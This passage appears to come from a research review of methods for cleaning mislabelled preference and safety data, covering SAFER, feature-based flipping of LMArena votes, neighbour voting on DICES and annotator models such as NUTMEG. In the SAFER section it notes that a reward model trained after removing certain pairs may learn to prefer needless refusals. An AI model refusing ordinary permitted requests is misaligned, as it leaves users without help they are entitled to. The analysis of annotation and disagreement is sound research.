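The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ across features, and it keeps rare features from ranking too high. Suppose $C$ is 100, and two features are both three times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. The feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while the one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02.

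GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that it rated 5. They treated the features more active in chosen responses as safe and the others as unsafe.

The score of a preference pair compares the two responses on these 32 features alone:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(\text{chosen})}{\text{length of chosen}} - \frac{\Phi(\text{rejected})}{\text{length of rejected}},$$

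where $\Phi$ is the total activation of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, and length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the chosen response has a total of −400 over 100 tokens, and the rejected one has a total of 100 over 50 tokens, the score is −4 − 2 = −6. SAFER removes the pairs with the lowest scores and trains a new reward model on the rest. This resembles removal by score gap, except that only safety features count.

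### A gain of fourteen answers

Shi and colleagues tested the new reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions, which was 92.3% for the 1B model and 94.9% for the 3B model before any removal.

| Pairs removed | 1B, SAFER | 1B, score gap | 1B, random | 3B, SAFER | 3B, random |
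|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| 4% | 94.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 6% | 93.3 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| 8% | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 94.7 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

SAFER beat random removal in all ten comparisons, which would be unlikely if its choice of pairs made no difference. But the gains are small. RewardBench has 740 safety questions, so the rise from 92.3% to 94.2% is 14 more correct answers, and the lead over random removal at 4% is nine. Shi and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

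They also tested 11 variants, changing the layer, the number of features, the size of the autoencoder and other details one at a time. With 4% of pairs removed, the variants scored between 91.8% and 93.9% on the 1B model and averaged 92.9%, about the same as random removal. Across all five removal rates, the variants averaged 92.9% and random removal 92.3%. The method therefore probably has a real effect on the benchmark, but the 94.2% score looks like a lucky result.

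Removing more than 4% did not help further. Shi and colleagues suggest that removing more discards rare boundary cases that help a reward model generalise. But when they halved the size of the autoencoder, accuracy peaked at 94.5% with 8% removed. When they took the activations from an earlier layer, accuracy was highest with 8% and 10% removed. The peak at 4% may therefore be partly due to chance.

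They don't report how many of the removed labels were wrong, but they print six pairs with negative scores to illustrate individual features. One label looks like an error, because the annotator preferred advice on secretly using someone's personal information to a response that discouraged it. Others are sensible. When a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, the annotator preferred writing advice to a refusal that took the poison literally. In the pair with the lowest score, −7.26, the annotator preferred a list of mildly rude phrases to a string of obscenities.

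The poison example shows the same problem as using difference vectors that ignore the prompt. A reward model trained without such pairs may learn to prefer needless refusals.

### Putting names to preferences

Movva and colleagues do not need a reward model. They embed both responses of a pair with a general-purpose OpenAI model, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, with an average of four active per pair. The sign of each active feature shows which response has more of it.

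GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a name for the feature. A smaller model then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits the name better. Movva and colleagues keep the name only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred.

On average, these features capture 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but on Anthropic's data they capture only 30%. Part of the missing information is probably in the prompt. On Anthropic's data, adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised the accuracy of embedding-based predictions from 0.647 to 0.674, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

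Movva and colleagues also used the features to flip up to 1,000 of LMArena's votes against refusals, choosing the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes answered 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 correctly, where guessing would give 25%. With 1,000 votes flipped, the trained model answered 46.2% correctly. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

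The same flips changed LMArena's vote-based chatbot ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. The ranking therefore depends partly on how one treats votes against refusals.

### Differences between annotators

One of the seven datasets, Community Alignment, records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each feature's effect separately for each annotator. They assumed that these effects follow a bell curve around the average, with a spread $\tau$ that measures how much annotators differ.

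Annotators disagreed most about the feature for prose rather than lists. Its average effect was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but its spread was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A method that flagged votes for prose because most similar votes favor lists would mainly flag votes from these annotators. A vote for prose is unlikely to be a mistake if the annotator regularly chooses prose.

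Some preferences varied with annotators' backgrounds. For example, the effect of mentioning environmental sustainability differed with politics and country, and the effect of prose differed with age, gender and education. Movva and colleagues suggest personalizing chatbots only on low-risk features such as formatting. Adjusting for prose alone, using 16 conversations from each annotator, improved predictions of that person's other choices by about 1%.

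### Finding mistakes and enforcing a standard

The flipped LMArena votes were probably not mistakes. In one printed example, a user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor whose companions had "mysteriously" disappeared, strongly hinting that the survivor ate them. One chatbot wrote the interview, the other declined because of the implied harm, and the voter chose the interview. Someone who wanted a dark comic story would be unlikely to change that vote on reflection. LMArena asks people which response they prefer, so the vote also followed the instructions.

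Flipping it overrules a sincere choice and enforces a standard of safety that the voter did not share.

The same objection applies to SAFER. It removes pairs whose chosen response looks unsafe according to 32 features that GPT-4o classified as relevant to safety, without estimating whether the annotator made a mistake. *WildReward* (2026) is similar. It derives training data from users' reactions to a chatbot and treats complaints about correct refusals as noise to correct, even though those complaints accurately show that the users were annoyed. The correction affected few examples but improved results on safety benchmarks.

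Benchmark scores cannot show which of the two kinds of change occurred. RewardBench measures agreement with its own labels, which reflect a standard of safety, so accuracy rises whenever the training labels move closer to that standard.

Developers can have good reasons to enforce a standard. A chatbot that gives instructions for a crime can harm people who had no part in the vote, and a user's satisfaction with the answer does not settle whether the chatbot should give it. But enforcing a standard is a policy decision, and a developer who describes it as correcting 1,000 errors misreports what the annotators did. Checking for a label error means finding out whether the annotator would stand by the label, whereas enforcing a policy requires checking that the policy is right and that each label violated it before being flipped.

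Named features have an advantage over distances because they let people state the cleaning as a rule, such as "We reversed votes that favoured explicit content over a refusal". Others can then examine the rule, reject it or narrow it to certain requests. A neighbour vote doesn't produce such a rule. Someone can read the ten neighbours that outvoted a label, but the next label will have ten different neighbours, and nobody has stated what the flagged labels have in common.

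*From Weights to Words* gives some evidence that people can use such names. In two experiments with about 450 participants each, a program inferred people's preferences from their choices between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. It described these preferences in words, such as a liking for emotional depth, and participants could correct the descriptions. Their corrections improved the program's predictions of new choices.

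A feature's name can still mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, as when a user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and one response recommended renting or buying second-hand. A developer who read only the name might have concluded that the annotators cared little about the environment and changed reasonable votes, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

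Many names also describe their features only loosely. Across the seven datasets, the average correlation between a feature and judgments based on its name was 0.33, and about 12 of the 32 features had no name that passed the test. *From Weights to Words* found that its named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between chatbot responses.

SAFER's published list of features contains a likely mistake, which readers can find only because the features have descriptions. According to both GPT-4o and a human reader, one feature is active in texts that *avoid* violence and promote respect, but SAFER classes it as unsafe and subtracts it from a response's score. In one printed pair, the annotator preferred a refusal to write a story linking offensive traits to a French accent, and the pair received a negative score.

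## What a neighbour vote does to minority judgments about safety

To work out what a neighbour vote does to minority judgments, we need a dataset in which many people of known backgrounds labelled the same items. DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations from the first section, is such a dataset.

### Who disagrees in DICES

Aroyo and colleagues took the conversations in DICES from a set of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the smaller part of DICES, with 350 conversations, they recruited raters in the United States and aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Every rater judged every conversation. Of the 104 raters who passed the quality checks, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Just over 60% of their ratings were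 "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The quality checks may themselves have removed some minority judgments from the dataset. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign, although they also inspected each suspect's answers by hand. Judging by the published counts, 14 of the 19 people they removed from this part of the dataset were men and none were Latine.

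Agreement among the remaining raters was low. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.145 to 0.215 within racial groups. Given the mix of ratings in DICES, an alpha of 0.2 means that two raters agree about 58% of the time, compared with 48% by chance.

They also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that members share a view that outsiders do not.

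| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Most of the differences in the table are tentative, because after a correction for testing many groups at once, only two of the DICES results in the main analysis remained significant: Latine women's agreement with everyone else and White men's ratio of "safe" to "unsafe" ratings.

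Some conversations divide groups much more sharply. In one, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, against 36% of White raters. They chose the conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. In their statistical model of 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations in DICES, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. For example, the odds that an East Asian woman called a conversation unsafe were about half those for a White man. The paper contradicts itself on age. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

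*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares DICES with four other datasets of subjective judgments and describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak. A language model trained on the ratings did best on DICES, while the paper's own model, designed to learn from annotators' backgrounds, did worse. A rater's background therefore predicts most of that person's labels poorly, though it matters a great deal for a few conversations.

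### Rules that groups apply and the majority does not

A difference in ratings doesn't show what people object to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the objections from the labels. A language model checks each conversation for a list of concepts, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot that changes the subject. An algorithm then looks for a short set of rules that reproduces a rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts that makes a conversation unsafe, and a conversation that matches no rule counts as safe.

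The first test of the method used labels from a controlled source. GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. With five language models as annotators, the rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of labels.

For DICES, rules were fitted to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talks kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials had a rule that marked this exchange as unsafe, and older raters did not. College-educated raters had a rule against a reply that recommended tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. Raters with a high-school education or less called that reply safe.

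Oesterling and colleagues then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority of all raters. Most groups had rules of their own that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Training a model on majority labels would exclude these objections.

Some of the pattern would appear even if the groups did not differ. Suppose every rater has a 40% chance of calling a certain conversation unsafe. A majority of the 62 women in the original pool would call it unsafe about 4% of the time, but a majority of the 16 multiracial raters would do so 14% of the time, because a small sample varies more. The study also used all 123 original raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. With only 350 conversations, a rule that combines three or four concepts may describe one conversation and not a general policy.

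One suggested remedy is to add each group's extra rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group objects to it. This would preserve objections, but not a minority's judgment that a conversation is safe, because the rules can only mark conversations as unsafe.

### Ten neighbours against a fifth of the raters

Most training datasets keep only one label per item, so a neighbour vote can count only one label from each neighbour. In a hypothetical region of the embedding space, all the conversations are very similar. One rater in five sincerely considers them harmful, and the rest consider them safe. Each conversation keeps the label of one randomly chosen rater.

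SimiFeat's simpler version puts each label to a vote among the ten nearest neighbours. The number $X$ of "harmful" labels among the ten follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X=j) = \binom{10}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,10-j}.$$

The ten neighbours outvote a "harmful" label when at most four of them share it, which happens 96.7% of the time. They outvote a "safe" label only when at least six of them are labelled "harmful", which happens 0.6% of the time. A tie leaves the label unchanged.

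Out of 1,000 such conversations, the vote flags about 193 of the 200 "harmful" labels and 5 of the 800 "safe" ones. Deleting the flagged items reduces the share of "harmful" labels from 20% to 0.8%, and flipping their labels instead reduces it to 1.2%. A classifier trained on either version would learn to predict that almost nobody objects to these conversations.

Larger minorities fare better, but the vote still shrinks them:

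| People who say "harmful" | "Harmful" labels flagged | "Safe" labels flagged | "Harmful" share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 96.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 85.0% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 63.3% | 16.6% | 22.7% |

Using more neighbours makes the vote overrule minority labels more often, which would be an improvement if those labels were random misclicks. With twenty neighbours, the vote overrules a "harmful" label from the 20% minority 99.7% of the time.

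Which view is in the minority also depends on which raters the developer hired. In DICES, 61 of the 104 raters, a majority, called the lynching conversation unsafe. If raters split the same way on neighbouring conversations, the vote would flag 19% of the "unsafe" labels and 60% of the others. If the pool instead had nine White raters for every Black rater, and 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters still called the conversation unsafe, the share of "unsafe" labels would drop to 39%. The vote would then flag 65% of the "unsafe" labels but only 16% of the others.

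These figures are calculated on the assumption that neighbouring conversations divide people in the same proportions, which is never exactly true. An experimenter could test them directly on DICES by keeping one randomly chosen rating per conversation, running the cleaning method, repeating this many times, and counting how often it flags each group's labels. The test would be limited by the size of the dataset, because ten neighbours are about 3% of its 350 conversations and many of them would be about a different topic.

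When a dataset has several ratings per item, a labelling rule can preserve minority judgments before any neighbour vote. The 30% toxicity threshold in Civil Comments did this for minorities larger than this one. Such a rule can't be applied to a dataset with only one rating per item.

### Why embeddings and single labels cannot separate the two

No refinement of SimiFeat would solve the problem. The argument for this is a comparison of two imaginary datasets that contain the same conversations.

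1. Both datasets consist of an embedding and one label for each item, with no record of who gave the label.
2. In the *sincere* dataset, nobody makes mistakes. A fifth of people consider any conversation in the region harmful, and a randomly chosen person labels each one. Every label therefore has an independent 20% chance of being "harmful".
3. In the *misclick* dataset, everyone considers the conversations safe, but people click "harmful" by accident a fifth of the time. Every label again has an independent 20% chance of being "harmful".
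4. Any particular pattern of labels is therefore equally likely in both datasets. A pattern with $h$ "harmful" labels among $n$ items has probability $0.2^h\,0.8^{\,n-h}$ either way.
5. The flags depend only on the data that the method receives, so it flags the same labels with the same probability in both.

In the misclick dataset, the ten-neighbour vote has a precision and recall of about 97%. In the sincere dataset, it flags just as many labels, and every flag is a false alarm. Confident learning and loss ranking have the same limit if they learn only from these data. Collecting more conversations would not help, because the two datasets stay identical at any size. Better embeddings would not help either, because the example already assumes that neighbours are as alike in content as possible.

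Real datasets probably contain both sincere dissent and slips. If a share $s$ of people sincerely say "harmful" and everyone clicks the wrong button with probability $e$, the share of "harmful" labels is $s(1-e) + (1-s)e$. Many combinations give 20%:

| People who sincerely say "harmful" | Misclick rate | Share of "harmful" labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 79% |
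| 10% | 12.5% | 56% |
| 15% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who sees only the labels cannot tell which row describes the dataset, so the precision of the flags could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%.

A method can escape the argument only by using information that the argument's first premise rules out. A record of who gave each label would help, because a sincere dissenter should dissent again on similar items, while a misclick should not recur. NUTMEG, a statistical model of annotators and their backgrounds, uses this kind of information. A language model that reads the texts adds outside knowledge, but no evidence of what the annotator meant to click.

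### Do minority views gather on certain topics?

One objection is that accidental errors and dissent would be distributed differently, because people misclick on any subject but dissent on subjects that matter to them. A region with unusually many "harmful" labels would then suggest sincere disagreement.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports research in which annotators were much more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. It also warns that statistical models can mistake a diversity of views for error.

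*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a toxicity classifier that takes into account both the annotator's racial group and the group that a post targets. The paper tests it on posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, using the viewpoint of annotators who belonged to the targeted group. It reached an average F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for a classifier given only the target group and 0.55 for one that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text. The three classifiers also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including the annotator's group, but the results fit the idea that people judge posts about their own group differently.

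If misclicks were spread evenly, the objection would be strong. Suppose 2% of labels are "harmful" on topics where nobody sincerely objects, and 20% are "harmful" in one region. A uniform misclick rate of 2% would account for only about 8% of the "harmful" labels in that region, and the other 92% would be sincere.

However, people's mistakes also cluster on certain topics. Oesterling and colleagues found DICES raters who seemed to have misread the task. They were told to judge the chatbot's last reply, but they called a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* had said something harmful. Under the instructions these are label errors, and they fall on conversations about racism or violence, where sincere objections are also likely. The same study found raters who considered it unsafe for a chatbot to dodge a harmful remark without rejecting it, or to ask a friendly follow-up question. The instructions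 did not settle either case, so these labels may be sincere. In a neighbour vote, all three kinds of label appear as extra "unsafe" labels on offensive topics.

Clustering also doesn't protect dissenting labels from the vote. SimiFeat compares each label only with its ten neighbours, so it flags 96.7% of the "harmful" labels in the region regardless of how common they are elsewhere. The clusters would be more useful as a warning to developers, who could compare the share of flagged labels across topics and have people read the labels wherever that share is unusually high.

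### Noise correction and small groups

Small groups may benefit less from noise correction even when every item has one true label. Yang Liu, one of SimiFeat's developers, analysed this problem mathematically in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021). The paper simplifies a group of similar items to a single item that appears several times in a dataset, each time with an independent and possibly wrong label.

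The analysis covers *loss correction*, which deletes nothing and instead uses the noise transition matrix to adjust the training loss. If both classes have the same error rate $e$, and a share $p$ of the item's labels are "harmful", the adjustment has the same effect as training on the share

$$p' = \frac{p-e}{1-2e},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose $e$ is 20% and a safe item appears three times. If one label is wrongly "harmful", the correction lowers the "harmful" share from 33% to 22%, which is an improvement. If two are wrong, it raises the share from 67% to 78%, and the model does worse than it would have done with the uncorrected labels.

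The correction always pushes towards the item's most common label, so it makes the labels less accurate when most of them are wrong. An item that appears three times has exactly two wrong labels 9.6% of the time, whereas an item that appears eleven times has a majority of wrong labels only 1.2% of the time. Liu proves general versions of both results and shows that *peer loss*, a method that does not need the matrix, has the same weakness with rare items.

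The formula can also erase minority judgments, even common ones. If 20% of people sincerely call an item "harmful" and the developer mistakes this for a 20% error rate, then $p$ and $e$ are equal and $p'$ is zero. The model learns that nobody considers the item harmful, just as it would after a neighbour vote, even though every label is still in the dataset.

Liu's theorems assume that a network reproduces each item's label shares exactly, and the main analysis does not cover neighbour voting. Rare items do not necessarily come from a minority group, though Liu considers the results especially worrying when they do.

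In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped labels in Civil Comments and in several tables of personal data on subjects such as income and employment. They then measured the effect on calibration for groups of people. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be positive.

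In every dataset, errors in the training labels changed the calibration error by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Even a 5% error rate could have a marked effect on the smallest group. Each group had the same proportion of flipped labels, so a higher error rate does not explain the difference. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a small group leaves the model too few correct examples to learn from. Errors in the test labels had a similarly unequal effect, so a fairness audit is least reliable for the groups it is most likely meant to protect.

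The researchers then tried three training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. Calibration held up well for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but it suffered for the minority even at low error rates. This comparison used only CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers had turned it into a two-class task and inverted 30% of the images to create an artificial minority. None of the three methods was a neighbour vote, and all the errors were random. The results are therefore a reason to check how cleaning affects each group separately, but they don't show how neighbour-based cleaning affects people who dissent.

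### Separate thresholds for each group

One proposed remedy is to clean each group's data by its own standard. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), by Yunyi Li, Maria De-Arteaga and Maytal Saar-Tsechansky, does this with a version of confident learning called DeCoLe. Ordinary confident learning sets one threshold per class, based on a classifier's average probabilities. DeCoLe trains a separate classifier for each group and sets a threshold for each combination of group and class.

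Suppose annotators often overlook abuse of group B. Among comments labelled "harmful", the classifiers give an average probability of harm of 80% for comments about group A and 50% for those about group B. One comment about group B is labelled "safe" but has a 60% probability of harm. A shared threshold near 80% would not flag this label, but group B's own threshold of 50% does. In tests on artificial data and on hate speech, DeCoLe found biased labels better than competing methods did.

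DeCoLe groups items by the people they concern, to find labels that are biased against those people. To protect minority judgments, a developer would have to group the *annotators* instead, so that only neighbours labelled by similar people vote on each label. The table applies this to the lynching conversation, again with nine White raters for every Black rater.

| Label | Flagged by a shared vote | Flagged by a vote within the rater's group |
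|---|---|---|
| Black rater, "unsafe" | 65% | 5% |
| Black rater, "safe" or "unsure" | 16% | 85% |
| White rater, "unsafe" | 65% | 73% |
| White rater, "safe" or "unsure" | 16% | 11% |

The separate votes protect the view that most Black raters hold, but they flag most of the labels from Black raters who disagree with it and even more of those from White raters who share it. The share of all labels flagged falls only from 35% to 33%, and each group looks more unanimous than it is. This would happen often in DICES because agreement within its groups is so low.

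Adebayo and colleagues propose using group data to rank training labels by their estimated effect on a group's calibration, instead of their effect on the model's overall loss. In their tests, this was 10% to 40% better at finding the labels that improve the chosen measure. It gives small groups more weight in deciding which labels to check, but a label with a large effect on calibration may still be sincere.

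All of these remedies require group data that many datasets lack. DICES has it because its raters agreed to report their race, gender and age, though they could decline to answer any of these questions. Small groups also provide few close neighbours. Gupta and colleagues note that many pairings of annotator group and targeted group make up only about 1% of the data. If one label in a hundred comes from such a pairing, finding ten of them means searching about a thousand items, and the most distant may have little in common with the label under review.

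## Telling mistakes from disagreement with more than one label per item

Embeddings and one label per item are not enough to tell sincere disagreement from mistakes, but information about the annotators can help. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected annotators' reasons for their labels, the statistical model NUTMEG uses annotators' identities and groups, and Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether annotators agree with themselves.

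### Asking annotators for their reasons

Each item in VariErr is a pair of sentences, and annotators decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose 500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. One of the researchers and three computational linguistics students each gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

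In one pair, the first sentence reads "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the second says that these students will be delighted by the sadness. One annotator chose entailment because savouring implies delight, and later stood by this explanation. Two chose neutral, and one of them later stood by it. The fourth chose contradiction because "savor" means to understand, but later rejected that explanation. Entailment and neutral therefore count as valid labels, and contradiction counts as an error. Counting votes could not have distinguished entailment from contradiction, since each had one vote.

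The annotators gave the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each label once per pair no matter how many people chose it. Of these, 749 were valid and 129, or 15%, were errors. Since a pair can have at most three valid labels, at least 125 pairs must have had more than one. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues left out the explanations that annotators had written and then rejected. Mistakes therefore caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained after the annotators reviewed their own explanations.

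If the other three annotators had decided by majority vote which labels were mistakes, they would have rejected at least 107 of the 749 valid labels, or one in seven. Only 642 labels had an explanation that at least two of the three accepted.

Self-judgment is also an imperfect standard. Annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, so some may have been persuaded to withdraw a defensible label. Others may have kept a wrong label.

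### How automatic detectors did

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious in several ways. The table shows each ranking's average precision and the number of errors among its first 100 labels.

| Ranking | Average precision (%) | Errors in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7 | 18 |
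| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

Datamaps trains a classifier on the labels and ranks them by the average probability the classifier gives each one during training. Metadata Archaeology is the only method here that uses nearest neighbours. It represents each label by the classifier's loss at each stage of training, finds the 20 most similar labels in a reference set whose errors are known, and counts the errors among them. It did little better than chance. None of the methods looked for neighbours among text embeddings, so VariErr does not show how SimiFeat would have performed.

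GPT-4 was the best automatic detector, but it had an advantage, because only the two GPT models could read the annotators' explanations.

The definition of an error also favored the rankings based on the four annotators. A label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it rejects it, so a label from one person needs one rejection and a label from three people needs three. People rejected 11% of their own explanations. If these rejections were independent, a label with one explanation would be an error 11% of the time and a label with two about 1% of the time. Labels with few supporters would then be errors more often even if people's votes were no guide to which labels were wrong.

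Ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties with Datamaps gave the highest average precision, 50.4%. Even when labels were ranked by the peers' judgments, annotators stood by 53 of the 100 most suspicious, so deleting those 100 would have removed more valid labels than errors.

### Language models in place of annotators

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, which comes to 20 minutes of paid work per pair. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to replace this work with four open Llama and Qwen language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote explanations for every label they could justify, then scored how well each explanation supported its label. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

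Three of the models produced explanations for all three labels on every pair, while people had used an average of 1.76 labels. Finding the errors therefore depended mostly on the scoring step. Measured against the errors that VariErr's annotators had identified themselves, the best of the 12 combinations of model and prompt reached an average precision of 26.8%, better than Datamaps but well below the peers. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones might do better.

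Zuo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removing the errors found by language models improves training more than removing those found by people. They trained two small language models on VariErr's labels and compared their predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers on other pairs. Removing the errors found by people lowered BERT's F1 from 0.58 to 0.55. Removing those found by language models raised F1 in all 24 tests, to as much as 0.64 for BERT.

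A second measure, however, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted split of opinion and the crowd's, got worse in 23 of those 24 tests. We would expect this if the language models had removed valid minority labels along with the errors. But the divergence can also improve just because predictions are spread more evenly across the labels. Training BERT on data that gave every pair all three labels equally produced a divergence of 0.12, better than the 0.17 from the annotators' original labels. We can't tell from either measure whether the removed labels were mistakes.

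Zuo and colleagues warn that language models could pass on their own social biases and marginalise minority perspectives. They suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for further review.

### One true label for each group

NUTMEG needs no explanations, but it needs several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extended an older model called MACE, which assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators sometimes ignore it. NUTMEG instead assumes one true label per item *for each group of annotators*. It describes the labelling of an item as follows:

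1. Each group $k$ has a true label $T_k$ for the item. Before seeing any data, the model considers all labels equally likely.
2. Each annotator $j$ pays attention with probability $\theta_j$, called the annotator's competence.
3. An annotator who pays attention gives the true label of their own group.
4. An annotator who does not pay attention picks a label by personal habit, giving label $\ell$ with probability $\xi_j(\ell)$.

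An annotator in group $k$ therefore gives label $\ell$ with probability

$$P(\ell) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[\ell = T_k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(\ell),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ell = T_k]$ is 1 if $\ell$ is the group's true label and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then searches for the competences, habits and true labels that best explain all the recorded labels together.

Take the joke about the deaf man at a concert, which two deaf annotators call harmful and eight hearing annotators call harmless. Suppose everyone pays attention 90% of the time and otherwise clicks at random. Each person then gives their group's true label with probability 0.95. The probability that the deaf group's true label is "harmful" is

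$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} = 99.7\%.$$

MACE has to find one label for all ten people, so it would choose "harmless" and treat both dissenting labels as lapses of attention. If the two annotators often dissented together, MACE would also lower its estimate of their competence. Huang and colleagues also assume that each comparison has a single true preference, so their reliability weights could penalise a group of annotators who share a different view.

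NUTMEG can also use annotators' records to settle disagreements within a group. If one deaf annotator, with a competence of 90%, says "harmful" and another, with a competence of 50%, says "harmless", the probability that the group's true label is "harmful" is 86%. The model estimates these competences from how often each annotator agrees with the group on other items.

However, NUTMEG treats sincere dissent within a group as carelessness. A deaf annotator who finds such jokes harmless would look incompetent if most other deaf annotators disagreed. In DICES, where agreement within groups was almost as low as agreement between them, the model would probably mistake many sincere labels for careless ones.

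### Results for NUTMEG

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five annotations. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed and the rate of careless labelling. As the groups disagreed more often, five rival methods, including MACE and a majority vote, became much less accurate for the minority, while NUTMEG remained fairly accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

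The simulation favours NUTMEG because the simulated annotators fit its assumption that each group holds one view. Even so, NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, about a third of items have no label from a group that makes up 20% of the pool.

Finding a small group's view therefore takes many labels per item. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items. NUTMEG found the minority's view with 92% accuracy from five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy when it made up 10%. Assigning the majority's view to the minority would have been right about 80% of the time, so NUTMEG's gain was about 12 percentage points. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of adding annotators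 at random.

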